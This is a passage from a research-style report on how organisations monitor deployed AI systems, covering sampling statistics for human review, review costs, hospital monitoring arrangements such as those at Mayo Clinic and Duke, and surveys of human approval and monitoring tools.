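The gain is small because most of the tool's flags are false alarms. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, show that when unread cases greatly outnumber read ones, the share of variance removed is about the squared correlation between human and machine scores. An organisation can save the same share of human labels without losing precision. They derived the result for comparisons between two systems and tested it on machine translation, but the same algebra applies to a single error rate. In the example, the correlation between flags and errors is 0.28, which squares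 to about 0.08, so the tool would save roughly 150 of the 2,000 reviews, or less than eight hours.

A tool with fewer false alarms would save much more. If this tool still caught 70% of errors but wrongly flagged 0.5% of sound decisions instead of 5%, the saving would rise to about 40%. The LLM judge in the earlier example, which caught 60% of bad answers, would save about a third of the expert grading.

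Gao and colleagues note that with the optimal weight, the method never does worse than human labels alone, but the organisation has to estimate that weight from its own sample. In the example, the sample would contain only about 14 flagged errors, so the estimate would be rough. For this tool, splitting the sample into equal halves is simpler, and it reduces the variance by 36% because it changes which cases people read.

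### Setting review rates by harm and reversibility

The number of cases people should review to prevent harm depends on more than the error rate. Reviewing one more case is worthwhile if the expected benefit exceeds the cost of the reviewer's time. The expected benefit is the chance that the case is wrong, times the chance that the reviewer notices, times the harm that a correction would avoid.

In the example, reviewers catch one error for about every 13 flagged cases they read, which takes about 40 minutes. They catch one for every 524 unflagged cases, which takes about 26 hours. Reading every unflagged case therefore makes sense only if stopping one error is worth more than 26 hours of a reviewer's time. That is plausible for a missed bleed on a head scan, but not for a chatbot that gives the wrong opening hours.

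The timing of the review depends on whether an error can be undone. If the harm is permanent, a review after the fact comes too late for the person affected. The table gives invented examples.

| Harm from one error | Can the organisation undo it? | Example | Suitable review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Yes | A chatbot gives the wrong opening hours | After-the-fact review of a random sample, plus customers' complaints |
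| Minor | No | A promotional email goes to the wrong customers | A guardrail, plus a sample from each batch before it goes out |
| Serious | Yes, if someone finds it soon | A bank wrongly refuses a loan | Approval by a person for flagged refusals, and prompt after-the-fact review of a sample of the others |
| Serious | No | Software passes a scan that shows a bleed | A decision by a person on every case, with regular tests of whether reviewers notice errors |

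Even in the last row, the example's reviewers would miss 40% of errors, so the organisation may also need a second reader or a better system.

In their guidance for hospitals, *AI Safety in Health Systems*, Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) recommend assessing each tool by how likely a safety event is and how severe it could be. They suggest that simple user feedback and periodic qualitative reviews may be enough for lower-risk tools, while higher-risk ones may need more robust oversight. They do not give review rates.

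In a survey of 518 US executives at companies with an AI governance policy, 66% said their company considers regulation when deciding whether a person must approve an AI system's action, 52% said it considers whether the action can be undone, and 49% said it considers monetary value or business impact (Gillespie, 2026, *45% of execs limit human AI oversight to high-stakes work*). The survey was done for Zapier, which sells approval software, and did not test whether the policies prevent harm. A limit based on the value of each action can also miss a $50 mistake that a system repeats thousands of times.

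### How long a fault goes unnoticed

Suppose a change in the system doubles its error rate from 1% to 2%. A random sample of 2,000 cases would contain about 40 errors instead of 20. If the organisation investigates whenever it finds 30 or more errors, it will investigate after about 96% of such samples, but after only about 2% of samples if the error rate is still 1%. These figures again hold only if reviewers judge every case correctly. How soon the organisation detects the change depends largely on how long it takes to complete 2,000 reviews.

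| Random cases reviewed each month | Review hours a month | Time to complete 2,000 reviews | Extra errors in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 20 months | 20,000 |
| 500 | 25 | 4 months | 4,000 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 1 month | 1,000 |

Larger faults show up much sooner. If the error rate jumps to 10%, a sample of only 100 cases will contain five or more errors about 98% of the time. At the normal rate of 1%, this happens in about one sample in 300. A small daily sample can reveal a breakdown of this kind. Detecting a gradual decline takes a larger sample or months of pooled results. If reviewers cannot judge a case until its outcome is known, detection takes longer by the length of that wait.

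The sample size needed for a given precision hardly depends on how many decisions a system makes, so reviewers have to check a larger share of a small system's decisions. The four hospital systems that Kopanitsa followed each made between 68,000 and 1,240,000 predictions over 18 to 24 months. The system with the fewest made roughly 3,000 to 4,000 a month, so 2,000 monthly reviews would cover at least half of them.

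Some hospitals have checked far less often. In the interviews for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, a chief medical informatics officer recalled a time when nobody monitored anything, and said the first rule was to check each model once a year. If faults can begin at any time, an annual check finds them after six months on average. In the example, a doubled error rate would have caused 6,000 extra errors by then.

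Routine checks can find declines in an AI system's performance. KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* describes an algorithm at the University of Pennsylvania Health System that predicts patients' risk of death and prompts doctors to talk with patients about their wishes. A routine check found that the algorithm had become 7 percentage points worse during the COVID pandemic at predicting who would die.

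### When to widen review

Joyce and colleagues recommend setting safety thresholds, each with an action plan, before a tool goes live. They also recommend preparing a substitute workflow in case staff have to switch the tool off. In the example, 30 errors in 2,000 reviews could prompt a second sample, in which reviewers look for errors concentrated in one group, branch or software version. If the second sample confirms the rise, every decision of the affected kind could require a person's approval until someone has fixed the cause.

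The time it takes to catch an error helps determine how far to widen the review. If the error rate among unflagged cases rises fivefold to 1.6%, reviewers need about five hours to catch one instead of 26. Reading many more of those cases may then be worthwhile even if the errors cause only moderate harm. But reading everything would take 5,000 hours a month, and an organisation with staff for 283 hours cannot quickly add enough reviewers. Reviewers who rush through the extra cases will miss more errors, so pausing the system may be safer.

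More review does not fix the fault itself. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* (Wang and Wang, 2026) describes a case at UW Health, a US hospital system where AI drafts notes from consultations. After a template change, the accuracy of diagnosis codes in the documentation fell from 79% to 35%. Monitoring identified the decline, and the hospital redesigned the template and retrained staff.

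An organisation also needs a rule for when to narrow review again, such as after two consecutive samples below the limit. Reviewers may be finding fewer errors only because they have become less attentive, so it makes sense to repeat the seeded-error test before narrowing review.

### What review costs

The largest uncertainty in the example's cost is the assumed three minutes per case. *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* reports that clinicians took a median of 9.4 minutes to extract information from a patient's records by hand and 3.6 minutes with AI assistance. Extracting information differs from checking a decision, but the figures suggest that three minutes is optimistic for a medical file. At 9.4 minutes per case, reading the flagged cases would take about 885 hours a month instead of 283.

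False alarms use much of this time. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow* projected that a clinic with 600 patients would spend 956 hours and $50,399 a year on heart-monitor alerts that require no action if it used ordinary monitors, and 397 hours and $20,929 if it used monitors with AI to filter alerts. Each unnecessary alert took about 11 minutes and cost about $10. Staff who check a tool's flags do similar work, although these clinics were monitoring patients' hearts rather than an AI system. At 11 minutes each, the 4,950 false alarms in the example would take more than 900 hours a month.

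Periodic audits also take staff time. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Got cash for the AI babysitter?*, auditing two AI models at Stanford Health Care took 115 hours of work spread over eight to 10 months. One person working full time could do that work in about three weeks, so an organisation that budgets only for the hours may badly underestimate how long the audit will take.

Complete budgets are rare. Wang and Wang cite a review of 117 economic evaluations of AI in which only 28% reported implementation costs and 57% reported operating costs. Their own review of AI in hospital operations found no monitoring cost figure that other hospitals could use. They distinguish between the work staff do, the value of the time it takes, and the money a hospital actually spends.

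In a study at three Taiwanese hospitals, a language model that drafted nursing handovers cost $1,871 to $2,464 a month to run and saved an estimated 474 to 981 hours of nurses' time, although nurses still had to check and correct each draft. The hospitals would save money only if the freed hours reduced overtime or staffing, or allowed them to treat more patients. The study did not measure the cost of monitoring the model.

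The European Commission's early estimate of the cost was low. When it proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that human oversight, where appropriate, would cost an organisation using a high-risk AI system €5,000 to €8,000 a year, or about a tenth of a full-time job. It based its cost estimates on assumed working times and average wages for a typical system, not on records of actual spending. A tenth of a job is roughly 170 hours a year, enough for about 3,400 three-minute reviews. That could cover a small system or a modest sample from a larger one.

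The estimate implies that a full-time reviewer costs €50,000 to €80,000 a year. Reading the example's flagged cases would take two full-time reviewers and cost €100,000 to €160,000 a year. The monthly sample of 940 unflagged cases would add about €17,000 to €27,000 a year. Reading all 100,000 cases every month would take about 35 reviewers and cost €1.8 million to €2.8 million a year.

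## How do organisations divide the work between reviewers and software?

Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, uses software to check whether its radiology algorithms are running and relies on people to notice when one produces a wrong result. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) give an insider's account of this arrangement in *State of the AI*. They found few, if any, earlier articles about practical experience of monitoring radiology algorithms. Duke and Vanderbilt, two other US health systems, divide the work differently, and so do an insurer, a lender and several public services whose staff have spoken to researchers.

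### Mayo Clinic's radiology department

The department uses 17 algorithms it developed itself, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Twelve outline body parts on scans, and five process images, for example by removing noise. People check the output of all 17, but the hospital formally records only some of their verdicts. For four algorithms, imaging specialists correct the outlines before a clinician inspects them. For another four, radiologists accept the output, send it for rework or reject it in an in-house viewer. Staff also review the output of the other nine, but no software records their decisions.

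| When | What software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | Emails IT staff about crashes and high memory use | Anyone who sees an error can submit a ticket, which software sorts by severity and IT staff investigate |
| Weekly | Shows each algorithm's runs, failures and drift on dashboards, and marks values outside set limits | The monitoring team looks into unusual values |
| Yearly | Compares the images that led to failures with those that did not | The team asks users for feedback and reviews each algorithm, as a steering committee requires |

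Software easily detects technical failures, which leave no output, for example because a computer has run out of memory. In an algorithmic failure, the code finishes normally but the result isn't useful, such as an outline around the wrong part of the scan. People have to find these failures, and they often report them in a ticket. For three algorithms, the hospital also keeps the outlines that specialists have corrected during routine work. The team can compare these with the originals, using the corrections as ground truth with little extra work.

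Even the number of times staff use an algorithm is hard to measure. Counting runs overstates use, because the hospital's routing software starts many runs automatically, whether or not anyone looks at the result. Counting responses in the viewer may miss some use, because a radiologist can read a result without clicking anything.

The team began monitoring in earnest in spring 2024. Before then, radiologists often had to tell the team that results were missing, which delayed their own reports. Cook and colleagues say the team can now find such problems before radiologists do. This is the department's own judgement, and the article does not estimate how many wrong results go unreported.

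### Duke, Vanderbilt, Stanford and UCSF

Duke Health, in North Carolina, builds on the system its staff already use to report patient safety events. Joyce and colleagues, one of whom works on AI governance at Duke, explain that these reports now include a marker for AI involvement. A separate repository collects concerns that are not safety events, such as a tool that is awkward to use or seems unfair. Dashboards then show leaders and oversight committees how many problems each tool has had, how severe they were and where they happened. Unlike Mayo's software, which measures the algorithms directly, Duke's counts what people report, so a fault that nobody notices would not reach the dashboards.

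Vanderbilt University Medical Center, in Tennessee, automates a wider range of measurements. Its VAMOS dashboard covers accuracy, drift, fairness and how staff respond to alerts, according to Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative*. Teams set limits for these measures and can look up current figures for a model, such as the one that predicts which patients will return to hospital. Depending on what they see, they may investigate the cause, notify colleagues, or correct or pause the model. Peter Embi, who leads the work, calls the software "a 1.0 version". He lists Mass General Brigham, UCSF and OHSU among the health systems in a group that shares the software, but membership does not show that they use it in routine care.

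*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes Stanford Health Care's framework, in which monitoring plans state what to measure, when to review it, who must act when it changes and what that person should do. Besides uptime and accuracy, the framework covers impact, meaning whether clinicians and patients still benefit. A model can stay accurate after doctors stop reading its advice, so measuring accuracy alone would not show that they had stopped.

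The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) had checked its AI systems by hand at planned intervals. UCSF's *First Continuous AI-monitoring Platform in Clinical Care* describes how a philanthropic gift will help the university move to real-time monitoring. In March 2025, UCSF appointed an executive director to develop the platform, according to Healthcare Innovation's *UCSF Creates Executive Director of AI Monitoring in Clinical Care Role* (2025). Both sources describe plans, so they are not evidence that the platform works.

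### Twenty systems in the Fabric repository

In *Documenting Deployment with Fabric*, Jorgensen, Brogle and colleagues (2025) studied AI use beyond hospitals. They sent more than 80 invitations over five months and interviewed practitioners about 20 AI systems in active use. In each interview, which lasted about 45 minutes, the researchers and the practitioner drew a flowchart of the system together. The researchers then sorted the systems by whether and how a person could affect the final output.

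| Level of human oversight | Systems | How the output becomes final | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 4 | The AI's output is final | A public mental health tool prepares a preliminary patient report for healthcare staff |
| Conditionally autonomous | 4 | The AI's output is final if the case passes a check; otherwise a person decides | An insurer's system denies some claims and passes the rest to an analyst |
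| Human-approved | 5 | A person must approve the output | A lender's system recommends a decision to credit officers |
| Human-led with AI assistance | 7 | A person may use the output in a larger piece of work | A radiologist uses an AI system's findings in a report on a CT scan |

The researchers recruited through personal networks, research partnerships, Slack channels and referrals from earlier contacts. The counts therefore show which arrangements exist but not how common they are. The researchers also say the repository cannot show whether any arrangements work.

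The insurer's software automatically denies a simple claim when it is highly confident that the claim should be denied. An analyst decides every other claim. This saves work, but nobody reviews the automatic denials, and denial is the outcome that hurts customers most. Customers can appeal, but Cigna expected few appeals of its PxDx denials. If this insurer's customers appeal as rarely, it would learn more by reviewing a random sample of its automatic denials than from the appeals.

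At the lender, credit officers make every final decision. The number of officers who must review an application depends on factors such as the size of the loan, so the lender spends more review time where an error would cost more. Having several officers review an application makes errors less likely only if each one reads the file.

Most of the human control over the public mental health tool comes before launch. A project board, a design authority, a technical designer and a group of people with lived experience all had to approve it. Once the tool is running, its output is final. All four autonomous systems are subject to regulation, such as data protection law. Jorgensen and colleagues point out that these possibly riskier systems have the least human oversight.

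The "human-led" group includes two chatbots, one for people with family court matters and one for residents of a local authority. In the family court example, the user is in control and keeps asking questions until they have an answer or decide to seek human help. A user who believes a wrong answer has no reason to seek help, so this control is much weaker than a check by trained staff. The local authority limits its chatbot to less risky topics, which reduces the harm a wrong answer can do. It had no specific AI governance when it built the chatbot but has since worked on a framework.

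Another system scores physical risks for people over 65 from videos of them exercising. One model turns the video into a moving skeleton, and a physiotherapist can ask for a new recording if the quality is poor. A second model then produces the risk report, which nobody checks before it becomes final.

Most of the practitioners could not point to best-practice guidelines for AI governance, although they could name regulations or industry standards they followed. A later study, *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, found similar gaps between AI use and the rules for it. The researchers interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, mainly about software engineering. One practitioner, from a national government ministry, said that 94% of its staff used generative AI every day while the ministry was still writing the relevant policies. The researchers propose that organisations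 run into trouble when they give an AI system more authority than their testing, records and oversight can support. This is a hypothesis from a small sample chosen for variety, and they leave it for later studies to test.

### From a signal to a decision

Several people have to handle a warning before anything changes. The table shows the steps that followed a safety report at Duke and a fault at Mayo, where an algorithm that traces nerve fibres on brain scans stopped running.

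| Step | Duke: a safety report | Mayo: an algorithm with no runs |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A member of staff reports an event that involved AI | A weekly email and a control chart show that the run count has dropped to zero |
| Triage | An AI clinical reviewer and a central monitor join the usual safety review and assess the severity | The monitoring team checks whether suitable images are still arriving |
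| Owner | The tool's clinical owner and model owner, named in advance | The monitoring team, with help from scanner staff |
| Investigation | Reviewers and owners look for the root cause | Scanner staff confirm that the description attached to the images has changed, so the routing software no longer recognises them |
| Correction | The owners carry out the remedy, and severe cases go to AI governance leaders | The team updates the routing rules, and until then runs the algorithm on request |
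| Record | The reviewer documents the cause, severity and remedy | The team collects its monitoring data for the annual review |

Mayo could detect this fault only because it counted each algorithm's runs separately. The nerve-fibre algorithm averages 29 runs a week, while the busiest of the 17 averages 8,158. If the team had looked only at the total, it would have seen a drop of about 0.3%.

A second Mayo algorithm, which outlines the prostate for radiotherapy planning, also fell to zero runs, because changes to the hospital's technical systems had stopped images from reaching it. The person who had originally proposed it said that another model already in use could do the job, so the hospital retired the algorithm permanently.

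Software can detect unusual activity, but people may have to find the cause, which isn't always a faulty algorithm. The Mayo team once noticed far more responses than usual to the results of its body composition algorithm. Most of the excess came from one new user. Through a conversation, the team learned that this user wanted the results of a kidney stone algorithm and had responded to the wrong entries in the viewer. Because responses in the viewer can add information to a patient's record, the team explained the mistake and improved its training material.

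A system needs a safe state to fall back on while people investigate. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* describes two trials of health apps that use AI to decide when to prompt each participant. In one, the computer ran out of memory during a daily update, and the algorithm kept using its previous decision rules until the next day's update succeeded. In the other, staff noticed that very few participants had any prompts scheduled. The algorithm was working correctly, but another part of the software had sent out blank schedules. The team fixed the fault the next business day and recorded which participants and decisions it had affected. A bank or hospital that keeps such a list can contact the people affected, which it cannot do if it records only that an average has returned to normal.

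The accounts from Mayo, Duke and Vanderbilt do not identify who can switch off a tool immediately. The hospitals may have settled this internally, but other organisations cannot learn the rule from these accounts. In the earlier example of 100,000 decisions a month, if the error rate doubles and only a committee can stop the system, a two-week wait for that committee adds more than 450 errors.

### Where the path breaks

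In *Beyond Deployment*, an interview for the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe), Susannah Rose, who leads work on AI governance at Vanderbilt, says a common failure is that a dashboard works well but nobody acts on the results. She says hospitals often spread responsibility for AI across imaging, cardiology and IT, so "nobody actually owns it". Rose is speaking from general experience and does not describe a specific incident. Jorgensen and colleagues found a related problem in other sectors, where sometimes the chief technology officer controls AI and sometimes the chief risk officer does.

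Safety reports about AI errors can also fail to reach the AI governance team. According to Joyce and colleagues, staff do not always know that a tool in their workflow uses AI, so they may attribute its errors to something else. Patients rarely see the tools. A safety report from either group may not mention AI, so nobody on the governance team will have a reason to read it. Duke's marker helps only when the person who fills in the form, or someone who reviews it, recognises that AI played a part.

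Even when reports reach the right people, those people can miss a pattern of failures. One Mayo algorithm outlines arteries in the neck and at the base of the brain, and specialists correct its work. When it failed, the specialists had to start from scratch, which raised the median time per case from 19 minutes to 44. The specialists often submitted tickets, but each case looked different to the staff who investigated it. The monthly failure rate rose through much of 2024, while its running average stayed below 5%.

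The team found the cause at the annual review, when it examined the failures together. Many came from a new type of CT scanner, but not all of that scanner's images failed. The algorithm failed on images that were unusually large or had very thin slices. It ran for more than an hour on some of them before stopping, longer than a specialist needed to do the job by hand. The team stopped sending such images to the algorithm and turned to a new model for the new scanners. A monthly comparison of failures by scanner might have revealed the pattern sooner, and the hospital already had the data for it.

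Unannounced changes within the hospital caused both of Mayo's zero counts, so the team could ask colleagues what had happened. An organisation that buys its AI system may have to ask the supplier. Jorgensen and colleagues found that deployers of bought systems had less control over how those systems worked, and that poor visibility between organisations could make failures hard to trace, report and correct. For example, businesses that used Claude during the routing fault of August 2025 had no routing records of their own to explain the worse answers.

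Joyce and colleagues recommend that hospitals require suppliers to highlight any version change that may affect patient safety, and that they agree on a process for reporting concerns. A small customer may lack the bargaining power to get these terms. If the supplier provides a version number, the customer can still record it with every output and check a fixed set of cases whenever it changes.

### Organisations that cannot copy Mayo

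Mayo's team built the algorithms, the routing software and the viewer, and it sets some of its drift limits using the data it used to develop the algorithms. A hospital that buys a finished product may have none of these. It can instead use its first few months of data as a baseline, but if the system fits its patients badly from the start, that baseline will make the poor fit look normal.

Staffing is another obstacle. IHI, a US organisation that works on healthcare improvement, reports that some health systems assign each model to a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional, but that most do not yet have the staff or money for comprehensive monitoring. Keyes and colleagues also list effort and cost among the challenges for health systems with limited resources.

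Small numbers make some of Mayo's simplest checks less useful too. If an algorithm averages 29 runs a week, a week with none almost certainly means a fault. But if a small clinic averages three uses of a tool a week, and cases arrive independently, chance alone will produce two or three empty weeks a year (52 × e^−3 is about 2.6). Waiting for three empty weeks in a row before investigating would almost eliminate these false alarms, but a real fault would then last at least three weeks.

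Some organisations focus more on checks before launch. Joyce and colleagues describe Bryan Health, a US health system where five groups cover clinical matters, IT and security, law, quality and data. Each group has a 12-question assessment for proposed AI tools, and a central workgroup decides which proposals need all five assessments. Bryan Health is still defining how it will monitor tools after launch. Other health systems make someone in IT the internal owner of a purchased tool. Staff then know whom to call, but an IT employee may not be able to judge whether a clinical output is right.

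Some organisations rely on the supplier's controls. One organisation in the Fabric repository bought a writing assistant with sensitivity filters and chose the least restrictive setting. Using the supplier's controls takes almost no staff time, but the organisation depends on the same company for both the system and its controls.

A deployer can also monitor a bought system from the outside. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* tested this under simulated conditions at two sites of the UK's National Health Service, using radiology tools from outside suppliers. The software checked the tools' inputs and outputs for drift. It also tracked how often people agreed with the AI, because growing agreement may mean that they have stopped checking. It could also mean that the tool has improved, so someone has to reread a sample of cases to find out which. The hospitals processed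 the data locally and could compare the AI's behaviour across sites without exposing patients' information.

Organisations with few cases can pool their results. Joyce and colleagues describe a registry at the American College of Radiology that automatically collects data on certain AI tools from participating organisations and reports back to each one. Because the registry has more data than any one participant, it can identify trends sooner. It can also help locate the source of a fault. If a tool gets worse at only one hospital, that hospital should look first at its own scanners, patients and staff. A change by the supplier is a more likely cause if the tool gets worse everywhere in the same week.

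## What do surveys show about the mix?

The accounts from Mayo Clinic, Duke and the Fabric repository describe particular arrangements but cannot show how common each one is. A survey could show this by asking each organisation whether people, software or both monitor its AI systems, but none of the surveys discussed here includes that question. They provide partial evidence, such as how often people approve an AI system's actions or how many companies have monitoring tools, from different kinds of respondents.

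One question in White & Case's *New frontiers* comes fairly close to measuring the mix of human review and automated tools. In 2025, the law firm and its partner Mergermarket showed 200 senior executives of life-science organisations a list of eight governance measures and asked which their company had. Just over half of the companies (51%) had an oversight committee to guide AI implementation, while 16% had tools that monitor AI systems, the least common of the eight measures.

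These totals do not show how many companies had both a committee and tools, but the share can be at most 16%. At least 35% had a committee without tools, and at least 33% had neither. A committee may meet four times a year to approve projects without ever seeing an output, so the 51% does not measure how many companies have staff who check the AI system's work.

*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports a survey question that directly compares human review with software. In August 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat asked 140 readers and panel members which single investment in reliability or evaluation would grow most at their organisation over the next year. Human review workflows came first with 30%, ahead of observability tools for live systems (26%) and automated evaluation (21%). However, the ranking depends on how VentureBeat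 divided the options, because the two software options add up to 47%. The question is also about growth, so a company with 50 reviewers that is about to buy its first observability tool would count on the software side.

### The nearest evidence side by side

Three surveys are mainly about people. ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security and privacy specialists, polled people in those fields worldwide. ISACA's *Most organisations cannot say how quickly they could halt an AI system* (2026) gives results for Europe only. Zapier asked US executives how much AI work people approve, according to Gillespie. The consultancy Avanade asked managers at large companies whether AI systems can act without review (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*).

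Two surveys cover software. Pacific AI sponsored Gradient Flow's survey of governance practices, and ModelOp (2026), which sells a governance platform, surveyed the use of such platforms. Three more surveys cover banks and other financial firms. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) reports the Bank's joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), another UK regulator. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports research by FT Longitude with SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI software. WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls* describes a study by Risk Benchmarking.

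In the table, the White & Case question is in the survey's own words and the others are paraphrases.

| Survey | Date | Respondents | Run or paid for by | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA, worldwide | 2026 | More than 3,400 professionals in IT audit, security, privacy and related work | ISACA, which sells training and credentials | How do people oversee AI decisions? | 36% approve most actions beforehand; 26% review selected ones afterwards; 11% step in only when alerted; 20% don't know |
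| ISACA, Europe | 6–22 February 2026 | 681 of the same kinds of professionals | ISACA | The same | 40% approve most actions beforehand; 26% review afterwards |
| Gillespie | 1–7 July 2026 | 518 US executives at companies with an AI policy | Zapier, which sells approval software | How much AI work do people approve? | 26% everything feasible; 29% most; 30% high-stakes actions only; 15% none |
| Pogorelec | Published November 2026 | 3,600 managers at companies with revenue above $500 million | Avanade | Can your team's AI act without routine review or human approval? | 54% to 59% yes, depending on the type of AI |
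| Gradient Flow | 14 February–29 May 2025 | 351 people, mostly from organisations with US operations | Pacific AI | Do you monitor AI systems in production? | 48% yes |
| ModelOp | Published March 2026 | 100 senior AI leaders | ModelOp | Do you use a commercial governance platform? | Nearly 50%, up from 14% in 2025 |
| White & Case | 2025 | 200 life-science executives | White & Case | "Which of the following do you currently have in place in your company?" | 51% oversight committee; 16% monitoring tools |
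| Plumb | August 2026 | 140 VentureBeat readers and panel members | VentureBeat | May AI agents make some production changes on automated evaluation alone, now or within a year? | 56% of those with agents, down from 75% in July |
| IT-Online | Published October 2026 | 300 banking leaders in 31 countries | SAS and Microsoft | Do you have real-time drift monitoring? Do you have defined "kill switches"? | 19% have the monitoring; 42% lack the switches |
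| Bank of England | Closed 31 July 2026 | 196 UK financial firms, 105 of which answered in full | The Bank of England and the FCA | Do you use AI agents, and how much autonomy do they have? | 80% use them; 2% give them broad autonomy |
| WatersTechnology | Undated | Apparently about 30 banks | Risk Benchmarking | Do you use tools to measure how well your human controls on generative AI work? | One in five |

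### How often people approve what AI does

ISACA's figure for prior approval is 36% worldwide and 40% in Europe. If the worldwide total includes the 681 European respondents, the figure for respondents elsewhere is about 35%.

One in five respondents worldwide did not know how people oversee AI decisions at their organisation. The share of respondents who work where people approve most actions could therefore be anywhere from 36%, if none of this group do, to 56%, if all of them do. Excluding the group gives 45%.

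This explains part of the gap between ISACA's 36% and Zapier's 55%, which combines the 26% who approve everything feasible and the 29% who approve most actions. Zapier's four published answers add up to 100%, with no share for people who don't know, and its respondents had to know about their company's AI decisions. Using ISACA's 45% instead of its 36% narrows the gap from 19 points to 10. Zapier also surveyed only companies with a documented AI policy and at least 100 employees. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports that a quarter of its respondents had no active policy.

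More than half of the managers in Avanade's survey said that the AI systems their teams use could act without routine review or human approval, from 54% for tools that write text or code to 59% for chatbots and virtual agents. Avanade's respondents described types of AI in their own teams, while Zapier's and ISACA's described a whole company, so Avanade's results can look like the opposite of Zapier's without contradicting them. For example, at a bank where officers sign every loan refusal and a chatbot answers customers by itself, one manager could truthfully tell ISACA that people approve most AI actions, and another could truthfully tell Avanade that the chatbot works alone.

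Avanade's figures also combine two answers: that the AI system acts within defined rules without routine review, and that it finishes whole processes with no human approval. Either system may still be monitored, for example by a guardrail that enforces the rules or a person who reads a sample of outputs every week.

These answers don't show whether people check anything. A doctor at Cigna who signed 50 denials in 10 seconds would have counted as a person who approves actions before they take effect. In Avanade's survey, 45% of managers believed their staff use AI output without checking whether it is accurate or suitable.

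In ISACA's survey, the 11% of respondents who step in only when alerted come closest to serial checking, although the alert could come from a customer's complaint instead of software. The 36% who approve most actions may also use monitoring software, so that figure is not the share who rely on people alone for monitoring.

### How common monitoring software is

Gradient Flow's 48% is often the easiest figure to misread, because it counts organisations that use any method to monitor production systems for accuracy, drift and misuse. A company where two analysts read 100 outputs a week could answer yes without owning a tool. White & Case asked specifically about tools, which partly explains its lower figure of 16%.

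Another problem is that many of Gradient Flow's respondents had little to monitor. Only 30% of the organisations had put generative AI into production, yet 48% said they monitored production systems. Some may have been thinking of older predictive models, or have described what they planned to do once a system went live.

The report gives conflicting figures for the share of small companies that monitor production systems, 9% in its key findings and 29% in its conclusion. The overall figure doesn't show which is right, because both imply plausible rates for medium-sized and large companies. Small companies made up about a third of the sample, so the rate for the rest would be roughly 67% if the 9% figure is correct and roughly 57% if the 29% figure is. Anyone who quotes one figure should mention the other.

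ModelOp reports that the use of commercial governance platforms rose from 14% to nearly 50% in a year. The survey had 100 respondents, so even a random sample would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The rise is too large to be due to chance if the two years' samples were of similar size, but a change in who answered could explain some of it. If ModelOp, a vendor, recruited respondents from its own customers and contacts, the survey would also overstate platform use in the market as a whole. A company that uses a platform may use it only to keep a register of its AI systems, without measuring how they behave.

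White & Case's survey included 50 healthcare providers. Half had an oversight committee, and seven (14%) had monitoring tools. Even if the 50 were a random sample, the true share with tools could be between about 7% and 26%. White & Case divided the providers equally among three world regions, so only about 17 were in North America, and the results do not represent hospitals nationally. Across the types of organization surveyed, the share with monitoring tools ranged from 8% of animal health companies to 26% of medical device companies.

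At least 62% of companies of each type, including healthcare providers, regularly used AI for medical purposes such as diagnosis and treatment support. Many therefore used AI in patient care without a monitoring tool. Some probably relied on radiologists or other staff to notice errors, but the survey did not record this.

### What financial firms report

The Bank of England and FCA survey is especially useful because neither institution has a product to sell. But participation was voluntary, as Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) notes, and firms may want to look careful when their regulators ask about controls. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) explains that most of the detailed findings come from the 105 firms that answered in full, and that they describe participants, not the whole sector.

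Among those firms, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Another figure, 2%, reported agents with broad autonomy, which would be about two firms. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to approve outcomes for customers, execute trades or start payments, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

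Firms had stronger controls before deployment than after it. Lewis Silkin reports that human approval, review before launch and supplier checks were widespread, while continuous monitoring and periodic review were significantly less common. Firms also knew much less about the systems they had bought than about those they had built. 77% relied on deep technical understanding for in-house systems, but only 24% did for purchased systems. For the most important purchased systems, 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts.

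techUK's *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption* (2024) reports that 55% of AI use cases in the survey's 2024 edition involved some automated decision-making. This figure and the 2% do not show a fall in automation, because the 55% counts use cases with any degree of automation, while the 2% counts firms whose agents have broad autonomy. The rise in firms using AI, from 75% in 2024 to 86% in 2026, also needs to be interpreted with care because the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed.

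Banks in FT Longitude's international survey appeared less cautious, and 76% expected autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031. This does not necessarily conflict with the UK results, which were about agents that firms had deployed or planned. The international forecast is for five years ahead and covers any AI, including a conventional scoring model that refuses loans by itself.

Only 19% of the banks in that survey had real-time drift monitoring. The share that monitor drift at all could be higher, because this figure excludes banks that compare their applicants with a baseline every month. Drift tests need a batch of cases, so a small lender may only be able to run them monthly.

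### Who tests the reviewers?

Risk Benchmarking asked banks whether they measure how well their human controls work, a question most surveys leave out. One in five used tools to do this for generative AI, including two challenger banks and four of the six global systemically important banks that answered (banks so large that regulators worry their failure could damage the world's financial system). Other banks relied on judgement.

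If the six banks that measured their reviewers are one in five, about 30 banks answered. Even if those 30 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 10% to 37%. The difference by size is clearer, since four of the six largest banks measured their reviewers, compared with only two of about 24 others.

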